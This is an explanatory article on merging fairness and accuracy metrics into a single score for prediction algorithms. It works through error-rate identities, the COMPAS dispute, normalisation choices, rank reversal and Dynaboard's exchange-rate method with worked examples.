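# Combining Fairness and Accuracy Measures into One Overall Score for a Predictive Algorithm

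## What is being combined, and why is one measure not enough?

A prediction algorithm is a rule that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction, or a probability for each possible outcome. Banks use them to estimate whether a borrower will default, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. People judging an algorithm usually ask how close its predictions come to what happens, and whether it treats different groups fairly. Researchers have proposed many numerical measures for both questions, and which of several algorithms is best often depends on the measure used. An overall score is one number meant to express an algorithm's value based on all the chosen measures.

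Accuracy and fairness can conflict even in ordinary settings. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, describes a podcast service whose data show that women are much more likely than men to listen to true crime. If a new user is a woman with no listening history, recommending true crime because of her gender may be the most accurate guess available, but on a common view it is also somewhat unfair. The same conflict becomes serious when the prediction affects a prison sentence.

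### From predictions to four counts

In the simplest version of the problem there are two outcomes, and the algorithm returns the probability of one of them. A user who has to act on that probability picks a threshold, and the algorithm flags everyone whose probability reaches it. Cases in which the predicted event really occurs go by the name of positives, whether or not the event is welcome. Once the outcomes are known, each person falls under one of four counts:

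- true positives (TP): flagged, and the event occurs
- false positives (FP): flagged, and it does not occur
- false negatives (FN): not flagged, and it occurs
- true negatives (TN): not flagged, and it does not occur

Nearly everything below comes from these counts, taken separately for each group.

| Quantity | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | (TP + FN) / everyone | share of the group for whom the event really occurs |
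| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | share of the group whom the algorithm flags |
| True positive rate, TPR | TP / (TP + FN) | share of actual positives whom it flags |
| False positive rate, FPR | FP / (FP + TN) | share of actual negatives whom it flags |
| Precision, or positive predictive value, PPV | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged people who are actual positives |

The false negative rate is 1 minus the true positive rate (TPR), so either one can be calculated from the other. TPR divides by the number of people who had the outcome, and the false positive rate (FPR) divides by the number who did not. Precision divides by the number of people the algorithm flagged. Much of the argument about fair prediction is over which denominator is right.

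### Measures of accuracy

An accuracy measure is a measure of how close predictions come to what happened. The most familiar is the share correct, (TP + TN) divided by everyone. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to record how 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences evaluated their yes/no classifiers. The share correct was the most common measure at two of the three conferences, at over 50%.

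The share correct treats every error as equally bad, which makes its popularity a little odd. Flores and colleagues assign a loss of c to a false positive and 1 − c to a false negative, and let R be the average loss per case. When c is one half, the share correct equals 1 − 2R. Ranking algorithms by share correct is therefore the same as ranking them by average loss on the assumption that, say, a wrongful detention is exactly as bad as a wrongful release. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites criminal justice estimates that put the loss from a false negative at 2.6 to more than 15 times that from a false positive.

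The share correct also ignores confidence. With a threshold of one half, a forecast of 51% and a forecast of 99% both produce a flag, and both count as one correct prediction if the event occurs. Two other measures use the probability itself. Write s for the forecast probability of the event, and y for the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). For a single case,

$$\text{Brier score} = (s-y)^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to what happened}),$$

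and the score of an algorithm is the average over all cases. In this form lower is better. The two differ most in how they punish confident mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works out the penalty for a forecast of .99 when the event fails to occur: .98 on the Brier score and 4.6 on the logarithmic score. For a forecast of exactly 1 the Brier penalty would be 1 and the logarithmic penalty infinite.

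Conventions for the Brier score vary. *RCProb* (2026) adds up the squared errors for both outcomes instead of one, which doubles the score in yes/no problems. Kinney also adds over both outcomes, but puts a minus sign in front so that higher is better. These differences don't affect a ranking on the Brier score alone, provided the reader knows which direction is better, but the factor of two matters when someone adds the Brier score to another measure.

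What recommends these two scores is a property that statisticians call strict propriety. A scoring rule is a function that assigns a number to each pair of a forecast and an outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write S(P, Q) for the penalty that a forecaster should expect from announcing the probabilities P when the true probabilities are Q. The rule is proper if

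$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. In other words, a forecaster who wants the best expected score has to report exactly what she believes.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability .7. If she reports .7, her expected Brier penalty is .7 × .09 + .3 × .49 = .21. If she exaggerates and reports .99, it rises to about .29, and if she hedges and reports .5, it is .25. Her expected logarithmic penalty also rises, from .61 for the honest report to 1.39 for .99. But if she is scored by the share correct, with a threshold of one half, any report from .5 upwards gives her the same 70% chance of being right, so she has no reason to prefer the honest one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* denies on these grounds that the share correct is proper. By Waghmare and Ziegel's definition it is proper, because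 no report beats the honest one, but not strictly proper, because other reports tie with it.

Kinney takes strict propriety as a fairly uncontroversial requirement on an accuracy measure, but infinitely many rules satisfy it. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that these rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. For example, say nine out of ten events occur, and one forecaster gives every event a probability of .99 while another gives every event .75. The first forecaster does better on the Brier score (.098 against .113, where lower is better). She does worse on the logarithmic score (.470 against .398, where lower is also better), because it penalizes her one confident miss heavily.

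The Brier and logarithmic scores also disagree because they weight the possible costs of errors differently. Flores and colleagues suppose that the evaluator does not know the cost c of a false positive. The Brier score is then the average cost of using the algorithm's probabilities, with every value of c between 0 and 1 counting equally. The logarithmic score multiplies each cost by 1/(c(1 − c)) before adding them up, which gives much more weight to situations where one kind of error is far worse than the other. Choosing between the scores is therefore partly a judgement about which mistakes matter, even before fairness is considered.

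### Fairness notions and fairness metrics

In *An Ontology for Fairness Metrics*, Franklin, Bhanot and colleagues (2022) catalogue the ways researchers define and measure fairness, because the same idea appears under different names in different papers and non-experts cannot easily tell which metric to use. They distinguish fairness notions from fairness metrics, which people often confuse. A fairness notion is a condition that an algorithm meets or fails, such as equal true positive rates across groups, and a fairness metric is a number that measures how far an algorithm is from meeting that condition.

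Kinney counts 18 metrics and 39 notions in the catalogue. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) lists 34 notions, so the total depends on who compiles the list. McGuinness, Powers and colleagues (*Fairness Metrics Ontology*, 2022) maintain the online edition, which has since grown to cover algorithms that predict quantities and algorithms that sort cases into clusters. This edition also records where the same notion has several names. For example, the requirement that groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate is called "equalized odds", "disparate mistreatment" or "conditional procedure accuracy equality", depending on the source.

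Some notions of fairness can't be measured from the four counts alone. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar treatment, whatever their group, so it needs a measure of similarity. Causal notions need a diagram of which attributes influence which. The notions that matter most for what follows compare two groups, and the obvious metric for each is the difference between the two groups' rates.

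| Metric | Difference between the two groups in | Notion met when it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gap | share of people flagged by the algorithm | statistical parity |
| True positive gap | share of actual positives who are flagged | equal opportunity |
| False positive gap | share of actual negatives who are flagged | equalized odds, if the true positive gap is zero too |
| Precision gap | share of flagged people who are actual positives | predictive parity |

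All four are absolute differences, so the sign drops out and smaller is better.

Subtraction is one of several ways to compare the groups' selection rates, and a ratio is another. The ontology of McGuinness and colleagues records a conventional ratio test, under which the disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least .80 of the other group's. If an algorithm selects 45% of one group and 35% of the other, the difference is .10, which may sound modest, but the ratio is .78, which fails the test. So even someone who cares about a single notion of fairness still has to choose a metric for it.

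### Three algorithms

To illustrate the conflict, suppose three algorithms, A, B and C, each make predictions about the same 1,000 people, split into two groups of 500. The event being predicted occurs for 250 people in group 1, a base rate of 50%, and for 150 people in group 2, a base rate of 30%.

| Algorithm | Group | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 200 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
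| A | 2 | 90 | 35 | 60 | 315 |
| B | 1 | 175 | 50 | 75 | 200 |
| B | 2 | 105 | 70 | 45 | 280 |
| C | 1 | 165 | 35 | 85 | 215 |
| C | 2 | 110 | 90 | 40 | 260 |

Algorithm A correctly classifies 200 positives and 200 negatives in group 1, and 90 positives and 315 negatives in group 2, for a share correct of 805/1,000 = .805. It flags 250 of the 500 people in group 1 and 125 of the 500 in group 2, so the selection rates are .50 and .25 and the selection gap is .25. Among actual positives, it flags 200 of 250 (.80) in group 1 and 90 of 150 (.60) in group 2, a true positive gap of .20. Among actual negatives, it flags 50 of 250 (.20) and 35 of 350 (.10), a false positive gap of .10. Its precision is 200/250 = .80 in group 1 and 90/125 = .72 in group 2, a precision gap of .08.

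The same arithmetic for B gives a TPR of .70 and an FPR of .20 in both groups, so both gaps are zero, but precision is .778 in group 1 and .60 in group 2. C flags 200 people in each group. Its TPR is .66 in group 1 and .733 in group 2, its FPR is .14 and .257, and its precision is .825 and .55.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct (higher is better) | **.805** | .760 | .750 |
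| Selection gap (lower is better) | .25 | .10 | **0** |
| True positive gap (lower is better) | .20 | **0** | .073 |
| False positive gap (lower is better) | .10 | **0** | .117 |
| Precision gap (lower is better) | **.08** | .178 | .275 |

No algorithm is best on every measure. A has the highest share correct and the smallest precision gap, B has no gap in either error rate, and C has no selection gap. All three are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that for each one, no available alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. C's only advantage over B is its smaller selection gap, so an evaluator who left that measure out could discard C.

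A's lead in accuracy, by contrast, holds however the evaluator weights false positives against false negatives, as long as an error counts the same in either group. Over both groups together, A makes the fewest errors of each kind, with 85 false positives and 110 false negatives, against 120 of each for B and 125 of each for C.

The example is limited because its counts record flags rather than probabilities, so we have to use the share correct as the measure of accuracy. If we treat each flag as a forecast of 1 and each non-flag as a forecast of 0, the Brier score equals the share wrong (.195, .240 and .250). The logarithmic score is infinite for all three, so it cannot be used to rank them.

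### Why the gaps cannot all close

One might suspect that the example is rigged, or that a cleverer engineer could build a fourth algorithm with no gaps at all. Neither is the case, and the reason is an identity that links the quantities in the first table. In a group of N people, the number of true positives is pN × TPR, and the number of false positives is (1 − p)N × FPR. Among flagged people, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and rearranging gives

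$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}.$$

Chouldechova states this formula with 1 − FNR in place of TPR, which is equal to it. For algorithm A, the right-hand side is (.5/.5) × (.2/.8) × .8 = .20 in group 1 and (.3/.7) × (.28/.72) × .6 = .10 in group 2. Both match the false positive rates counted directly.

The base rate enters through the factor p/(1 − p), which the algorithm's designers do not control. It is 1 in group 1 and 3/7 in group 2. If an algorithm had the same precision and the same TPR in both groups, everything else on the right-hand side would be equal, so the FPR in group 1 would have to be 7/3 of the FPR in group 2. The exception is an algorithm that never wrongly flags anyone, because its FPR is 0 in both groups. Chouldechova's result is that when base rates differ, an imperfect algorithm that satisfies predictive parity must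 have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates.

Algorithm B has a TPR of .70 and an FPR of .20 in both groups. By the same identity, any algorithm with those error rates must have a precision of .778 in the group with a 50% base rate and .60 in the group with a 30% base rate. Better predictions would narrow this gap. With a TPR of .90 and an FPR of .05 in both groups, precision would be .947 and .885, and the gap would shrink from .178 to about .06.

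Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion theorem for algorithms that return probabilities instead of flags. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive the score .3, about 30% are positives, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: actual positives receive the same average score in both groups.
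- Balance for the negative class: actual negatives receive the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three can hold together only if the algorithm predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate.

The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Let x be the average score of actual negatives and y the average score of actual positives; by the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it. Dividing by the size of the group,

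$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

The equation must hold for each group's own p. If the base rates differ, a single pair of values for x and y can satisfy both equations only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1. The conflict arises because the factor p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, as it does in Chouldechova's identity.

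Kleinberg and colleagues show that an algorithm cannot even come close to meeting all three conditions unless its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* stresses that this limit is arithmetic, so it applies equally to a judge or loan officer who estimates risk by intuition.

Neither theorem covers statistical parity, which conflicts with accuracy even more directly. In the running example, a perfect algorithm would flag exactly the 250 positives in group 1 and the 150 in group 2, for a selection gap of .20. Any algorithm that flags the same share of both groups must make at least 100 errors in 1,000, because each person flagged beyond a group's number of positives adds a false positive, and each person short of that number adds a false negative. Equal selection therefore limits the share of correct predictions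 to .90, however good the data are. Whether that loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the use. Chouldechova finds statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

### The COMPAS dispute

These results appeared within months of a public dispute over COMPAS that made the conflict famous. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, sold by a company then called Northpointe and now Equivant. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The supporting analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, matched scores from Broward County, Florida, to later criminal records. It treated defendants who scored above 4 as flagged, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

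COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (45%), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23%). It missed white reoffenders more often, giving low scores to 48% of them and 28% of Black reoffenders.

Northpointe objected in Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* that ProPublica had chosen the wrong statistics, because they ignored the different base rates among Black and white defendants. The company instead compared how often defendants with the same score reoffended in each group, and found similar rates. In ProPublica's counts, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

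In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) explains that Northpointe started with the score and asked how well it predicted what people did, whereas ProPublica started with what people did and asked how the tool had scored them. Hellman treats these as separate concepts. In her view, precision bears on what to believe about a person with a given score, and error rates bear on how to treat people. She therefore treats a disparity in error rates as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

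Both sides had a defensible argument on the arithmetic. The base rates in Chouldechova's version of the data are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so COMPAS could not have had both equal precision and equal error rates across the two groups. By the identity, if COMPAS had had the same precision and TPR for white defendants as for Black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far from the 45% for Black defendants. COMPAS's gaps are fairly similar to those of algorithm A. From ProPublica's counts, its selection gap is .24, its true positive gap .20 and its false positive gap .21, while its precision gap is only .04.

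Some of these numbers are less reliable than others. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica had assembled the two-year data set, which inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The mistake distorts precision but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding about error rates still holds, while the precision figures for both groups need more caution. The data also record arrests rather than crimes, so if the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the measured base rates will differ for that reason too.

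The theorems explain the dispute but do not settle it. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation about which condition to give up. The COMPAS dispute involved only one tool and two standards. Kinney later used the same data to illustrate a proposal for scoring algorithms on several measures at once, and scoring A, B and C is a small example of that task.

Suppose an agency must rank A, B and C so that it can adopt one and name a second choice in case the contract falls through. Moving from A to B adds 45 wrong predictions per 1,000 people and widens the precision gap by about .10, but it reduces the selection gap by .15, the true positive gap by .20 and the false positive gap by .10. Moving from B to C closes the remaining selection gap and makes every other measure worse. To turn these trade-offs into an overall score, the agency would have to convert measures with different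 units or ranges to a common scale (normalisation), decide how good each possible value of a measure is (a utility function for that measure), and decide how much each measure should count. In a sum, that last decision is a weight, the number by which the agency multiplies a measure or its utility before adding the parts. The table of five measures contains none of this information, so the agency cannot rank A, B and C from the table alone.

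## How can a fairness gap and an accuracy rate be put on the same scale?

The agency could start with two of the five measures, the share correct and the selection gap, and rank the algorithms by

$$\text{share correct} - w \times \text{selection gap}.$$

With w = .05, A scores .7925, B .7550 and C .7500, so A ranks first. If the gaps are instead expressed in percentage points (25, 10 and 0 rather than .25, .10 and 0) and nothing else changes, the scores become −.445, .260 and .750, and the ranking reverses. The change of units multiplies the gap's influence by 100, because w × 100g equals 100w × g.

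A weight can therefore be interpreted only together with the scale it multiplies. If the agency announces that accuracy counts twenty times as much as fairness, nobody can tell what that means without knowing the units. The exchange rate implied by the score is meaningful on its own. It is the number of points of selection gap that one point of accuracy is worth, where a point is .01 of either. The rate is 1/.05 = 20 in the first version above and .2 in the second.

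This rate determines the ranking. A is 4.5 points more accurate than B, but its selection gap is 15 points wider. So A beats B if a point of accuracy is worth more than 15/4.5 = 3.33 points of gap, and loses if it is worth less. Against C, the break-even rate is 25/5.5 = 4.55. When two measures are added together, the usual normalisation methods affect the ranking only by setting this rate, sometimes without anyone having chosen it.

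### Scaling by the other candidates

Min-max scaling gives the best candidate on each measure a 1 and the worst a 0, and places the others in proportion:

$$u(x) = \frac{x - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}.$$

The formula also works when lower is better, because the top and bottom of the fraction both change sign. B's share correct becomes (.760 − .750)/(.805 − .750) = .18, and its selection gap becomes (.10 − .25)/(0 − .25) = .60. With equal weights, B scores .39, while A and C each score .50.

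The method guarantees the tie between A and C, so the tie isn't a finding about them. A has the best accuracy and the worst gap, so it gets a 1 for accuracy and a 0 for the gap. C gets the reverse, and both score .50. C would still score .50 if its share correct were .30 instead of .75.

A fourth algorithm, D, has a share correct of .60 and a selection gap of .05. D is useless because C beats it on both measures and, since only 400 of the 1,000 people are positives, an algorithm that flagged nobody would match D's share correct with no selection gap.

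| Algorithm | Share correct | Selection gap | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .805 | .25 | .50 | .50 |
| B | .760 | .10 | .39 | .69 |
| C | .750 | 0 | .50 | .87 |
| D | .600 | .05 | – | .40 |

Adding D moves B ahead of A, although neither has changed and nobody would adopt D. This effect, called rank reversal, occurs because D widens the range of accuracy from 5.5 points to 20.5, while the range of the gap stays at 25. Before that, equal weights made a point of accuracy worth 25/5.5 = 4.55 points of gap. With D included, it is worth 25/20.5 = 1.22, well below the 3.33 that A needs to beat B. A vendor selling B could exploit this by entering D in the competition.

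Before scaling, the agency could discard every algorithm that another one beats on both measures. That would remove D, but it wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that, instead of D, the agency adds an algorithm with a share correct of .81 and a selection gap of .40. The agency would keep it because it is more accurate than all the others. The min-max scores would then be .65 for A, .46 for B and .50 for C, so A would score higher than C instead of tying with it.

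Z-scores are the other standard choice. For each measure, the agency subtracts the candidates' mean and divides by their standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely they are spread:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}},$$

with the sign flipped for measures where lower is better. A z-score draws on all the candidates instead of only the two extremes, but it still depends on who they are. With equal weights, A, B and C average .05, −.16 and .11. After D joins, they average −.31, .20 and .67, so B overtakes A here too.

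The designers of HELM, Stanford's suite of tests for language models, have had to deal with this kind of dependence. HELM uses different metrics in different tests. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), its designers first ranked models by win rate, or how often each one beat the others, because averaging metrics with different scales is problematic. For a 2025 version they went back to average scores, partly because a win rate depends on which models are in the comparison. Win rates scale results by rank, as does a newer method called COPA.

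### Anchors chosen for their meaning

The agency can avoid rank reversal by fixing the two ends of each scale before it looks at the candidates. The formula is the same as for min-max scaling, except that "worst" and "best" are now values the agency has picked for a reason. For accuracy, it might set the worst value at .60, the accuracy of flagging nobody, and the best at 1.00, perfect accuracy. For the selection gap, it might use the largest possible value, 1, as the worst and the smallest, 0, as the best. With equal weights, A scores .63, B .65 and C .69. D scores .475, and adding it does not change the other three scores.

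Other anchors are just as defensible, and they produce a different winner. The agency might consider any accuracy below .75 unusable and any above .85 unattainable. With those accuracy anchors and the same gap anchors, A scores .65 and B and C each score .50. A point of accuracy was worth 2.5 points of gap under the first accuracy anchors and is worth 10 under these. Fixed anchors keep irrelevant new candidates from changing the ranking, but someone still has to justify the anchors.

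Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, built such a score for algorithms that predict which high-risk patients with chronic kidney disease will progress to kidney failure, so that doctors can treat them more intensively. Their data cover 67,901 patients, of whom 2,817 progressed in 2019. Missing a patient who will progress is much worse than a false alarm, so they measured unfairness by the gap in true positive rate between white patients and each of three other groups, Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients. They counted a gap only when the group's rate was below that of white patients.

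They started with an ordinary regression model that ignored fairness. They then fitted many alternatives that penalized the gaps to different degrees, and used a score to choose among them. Write a for a candidate's share correct and g for its true positive gap, averaged over the groups, and write a₀ and g₀ for the same two quantities in the ordinary model. Their score is the negative of

$$\text{loss} = \alpha \, \frac{g}{g_0} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_0 - a}{a_0 - .5}.$$

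The accuracy term is 0 for a candidate as accurate as the ordinary model and 1 for a candidate that is right half the time. The fairness term is 0 for a candidate with no gap and 1 for a candidate with the same gap as the ordinary model. The user picks a weight α from 0 (only accuracy matters) to 1 (only fairness matters).

In the running example, with A as the ordinary model, group 1 as the reference group and α = .5, the formula gives a loss of .50 for A, .07 for B and .09 for C, where lower is better. C's true positive gap of .073 adds nothing to its loss because it favours group 2. Adding D would not change any of these figures.

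With these anchors, setting α to one half is a fairly extreme choice, though it may sound even-handed. The ordinary kidney model had a share correct of .95 and an average true positive gap of .07. With α = .5, a candidate that closed the gap completely but was right only half the time would have the same loss as the ordinary model. Each point of gap is therefore worth about 6.4 points of accuracy. The anchors are the same for every candidate, but they depend on the ordinary model. If its gap, g₀, were twice as large, each point of gap would be worth half as much accuracy.

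The choice of α mattered less in this data set than one would expect. Nakamoto and colleagues tried ten values of α, each with three ways of combining the groups' gaps (weighting groups by size, weighting them equally, or taking the worst). These 30 scores led to only five distinct sets of penalties. For one way of combining the gaps, every α from .1 to .99 left the share correct at .95 and reduced the average gap from .07 to .01. The search had probably found a classifier that was much fairer with almost no loss of accuracy, which left little to trade off. The gap for Asian patients, who were only 2% of the sample, remained at .10.

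### Algorithms that predict nothing

A constant predictor, which gives everyone the same prediction, gets a perfect score on many fairness metrics. In the running example, an algorithm that flags nobody has a selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate of 0 in both groups, so all three gaps are zero. Its precision is undefined because it flags no one. An algorithm that flags everyone also has no gap in these three rates, but its precision equals the base rate in each group, so it has a precision gap of .20. If the algorithm that flags nobody replaces D in the min-max comparison, it scores .50, the same as A.

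This weakness is severe in the kidney score. Only about 4% of the patients progressed to kidney failure, so a classifier that flagged nobody would be right about 96% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary model. It would miss every patient who needed help, so its true positive rate would be zero in every group and it would have no gap. It would therefore score higher than the ordinary model and all the classifiers that the search selected, for every α.

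The search did not return such a classifier, because it covered only a limited range of penalties. But one of the existing methods that Nakamoto and colleagues compared against came close. It had a share correct of .96 and no gap for any of the three groups, but it caught only 14% of the patients who progressed, compared with 38% for the ordinary model. Nakamoto and colleagues are surely right to dismiss it as inappropriate because it misses so many patients, but their own score would have ranked it above the classifiers they recommend.

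The lower anchor for accuracy is part of the problem. A share correct of .5 may be a reasonable floor when half the cases are positives, but here flagging nobody gives a share correct of .96. Raising the anchor to .96 wouldn't help, because the ordinary model would then fall below it. Changing the accuracy measure would make more sense. For example, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate is .50 for flagging nobody and about .67 for the ordinary model.

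### Exchange rates estimated from the candidates

One could try to estimate the exchange rate directly instead of letting the choice of scaling determine it. The fullest early attempt was *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard for models that process text. It built on Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's critique of leaderboards that rank models only by accuracy. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020) treats people who consult a leaderboard as consumers with different preferences, and concludes that leaderboards should report everything that might matter to users, who could then re-rank the models for themselves. Dynaboard allowed this, but it also supplied a default ranking, which required default exchange rates.

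Dynaboard combined five measures:

- performance, usually as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate
- throughput, the number of examples processed per second
- memory saved, the memory available minus the memory used
- fairness, the percentage of predictions that stay the same after someone swaps gendered words or replaces names with names typical of another ethnic group
- robustness, the percentage of predictions that stay the same after someone adds typing errors and similar noise

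Unlike the gaps in the running example, this fairness measure compares predictions on two versions of the same text, regardless of whether either prediction is correct.

The exchange rates come from an idea in economics. An indifference curve joins all the combinations of two goods that a consumer finds equally good, and the marginal rate of substitution is the amount of one good she would give up for a little more of the other. To estimate the rate for a measure M, such as fairness, Ma and colleagues list the n models in order of performance, P. For each pair of neighbours on the list, they divide the difference in M by the difference in P and drop the sign. The average over all neighbouring pairs is the average marginal rate of substitution:

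$$\text{AMRS}(M) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|\frac{M_i - M_{i+1}}{P_i - P_{i+1}}\right|.$$

Dividing M by its AMRS converts it into units of performance. For example, if models give up half a gigabyte of saved memory for each extra point of accuracy, a whole gigabyte is worth two points. The overall score, or Dynascore, is the weighted sum of the converted values:

$$\text{Dynascore} = w_P\,P + \sum_{M} w_M\,\frac{M}{\text{AMRS}(M)}.$$

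By default, performance has a weight of one half and the other four measures have one eighth each. Ma and colleagues explain that if all five weights were equal, degenerate models could score highest on the strength of speed and memory alone.

We can apply the method to A, B and C, using the share correct as performance and the reduction in selection gap as M. From A to B, the gap shrinks by 15 points and accuracy falls by 4.5, a rate of 3.33. From B to C, the gap shrinks by 10 points and accuracy falls by 1, a rate of 10. The average rate is 6.67, which is high enough to rank A first, C second and B third.

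Adding D tests the method's assumptions. The formula makes sense if all the models lie on one indifference curve, so that each gains on one measure what it loses on the other. But C is better than D on both measures, so the two cannot lie on the same curve. In such cases, Ma and colleagues assume that the weaker model would be as good as the stronger one if it were ahead on M by as much as it is now behind, which lets them drop the sign. D's selection gap is 5 points worse than C's, so they assume D would be as good as C if its gap were 5 points better than C's. But C's gap is already zero, and a gap cannot be below zero.

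The step from C to D contributes a rate of 5/15 = .33, which pulls the average down from 6.67 to 4.56. A needs an average of 4.55 to beat C, so it stays in first place. But including D, an algorithm that nobody would use, shrinks A's lead over C from .009 to less than .0001.

### How the Dynascore ranked real models

Ma and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. These are their results for sentiment analysis, where a model has to judge the opinion expressed in a text such as a restaurant review:

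| Model | F1 | Throughput | Memory used (GB) | Fairness | Robustness | Dynascore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 7.50 | 4.80 | 94.08 | 79.21 | 71.31 |
| RoBERTa | 73.74 | 8.95 | 4.14 | 93.87 | 77.81 | 70.11 |
| T5 | 73.20 | 7.12 | 9.06 | 93.44 | 77.99 | 69.32 |
| ALBERT | 70.61 | 10.24 | 2.04 | 93.34 | 78.44 | 68.73 |
| BERT | 68.71 | 8.83 | 6.04 | 93.49 | 72.75 | 66.81 |
| Constant predictor | 35.93 | 35.14 | 1.07 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 57.94 |
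| FastText | 53.32 | 32.54 | 1.69 | 78.52 | 65.82 | 57.39 |

The first five are neural networks of a type that was then the state of the art, and the Dynascore ranks them in the same order as F1. FastText, an older and simpler method, scores 57.39. This is below the 57.94 of a constant predictor, which always returns the most common label in the training data. Swapped names and typing errors cannot change a constant predictor's output, so it scores 100 on both fairness and robustness.

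The published figures explain why the constant predictor scored higher than FastText. On this task, one point of fairness counts as much as about 1.9 points of F1. After weighting, fairness gives the constant predictor a lead of about 5.0 points, robustness adds about 3.9, and speed and memory together add 0.3. FastText's higher F1 offsets only 8.7 points of that lead. Ma and colleagues don't treat the result as a fault, because they hold that FastText's extra accuracy doesn't make up for its sensitivity to the altered texts. But FastText can help a person tell whether a review is favourable, which the constant predictor can't do because it gives every review the same label.

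This ranking also depends on the other models in the table. If we remove DeBERTa, the best model, and recalculate the exchange rates from the same published figures, a point of fairness is worth 1.6 points of F1 instead of 1.9, and FastText beats the constant predictor by about half a point. Rank reversal therefore affects Dynaboard too, and even a good model can trigger it.

The rates vary even more between tasks. On natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, a point of fairness converts into only about .18 points of F1, a tenth of its value on sentiment analysis. This is mostly because of two pairs of models. T5 and ALBERT differ by 1.95 points of fairness and only .13 points of F1, which gives a rate of 15 points of fairness per point of F1, and the constant predictor and FastText also give a rate of about 15. The other four pairs have rates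 between .09 and 2.2. When two models have almost the same F1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and that pair can dominate the average.

Ma and colleagues considered z-scores but rejected them because they work badly when a few models have extreme values. T5 uses so much memory that its average z-score is lower than the constant predictor's on natural language inference and hate speech detection. On hate speech detection, the constant predictor also scores slightly higher than DeBERTa, the most accurate model (.24 to .23). These are good reasons to distrust z-scores, but they assume that a constant predictor should score lower than a good model. On the same assumption, the sentiment results also count against the Dynascore, though less heavily.

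### Whose preferences do the rates express?

Facebook AI's announcement, *Dynaboard* (2021), describes the exchange rate as the average rate at which users are willing to trade each measure for performance. Ma and colleagues also describe it that way, but when explaining the calculation, they call it the rate at which model creators, as a group, make the trade. Only the second description fits the data, because the formula includes nothing about users.

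The rates probably don't express the creators' preferences either. Ma and colleagues trained the models in the table themselves, using standard settings, and nobody had tuned them for fairness as Dynaboard measures it. T5 came out 1.95 points fairer than ALBERT and 0.13 points less accurate, but nobody had judged that trade worthwhile. Economists distinguish between the rate at which buyers are willing to swap one good for another and the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. In a competitive market, prices tend to bring the two rates together. A leaderboard has no prices, and differences between its models are at best evidence of what is technically possible.

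Oddly, the less the models differ in fairness, the smaller the AMRS and the more each point of fairness counts. If the models were all equally fair, the AMRS would be zero and the conversion would be undefined. Ma and colleagues take this to mean that the creators value fairness infinitely and would not give up any of it for performance. A simpler explanation for equal fairness would be that all the creators had used similar methods and training data.

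The best defence of the default rates is that Ma and colleagues call them a starting point and expect users to adjust the weights. Doubling the weight on fairness has the same effect as halving its AMRS, so a user who knows her own exchange rate can set it through the weights. But she still has to choose the weights, and she can only do that sensibly if she knows what the default rates are.

They also warn that a Dynascore has no meaning apart from the other models on the leaderboard, and that it will change as new models arrive. They advise against quoting it out of context, and ask anyone who does to give at least the data set, the weights and the date. To avoid dividing by zero, they ignore differences in performance below .0001, and they acknowledge that another threshold could change the ranking.

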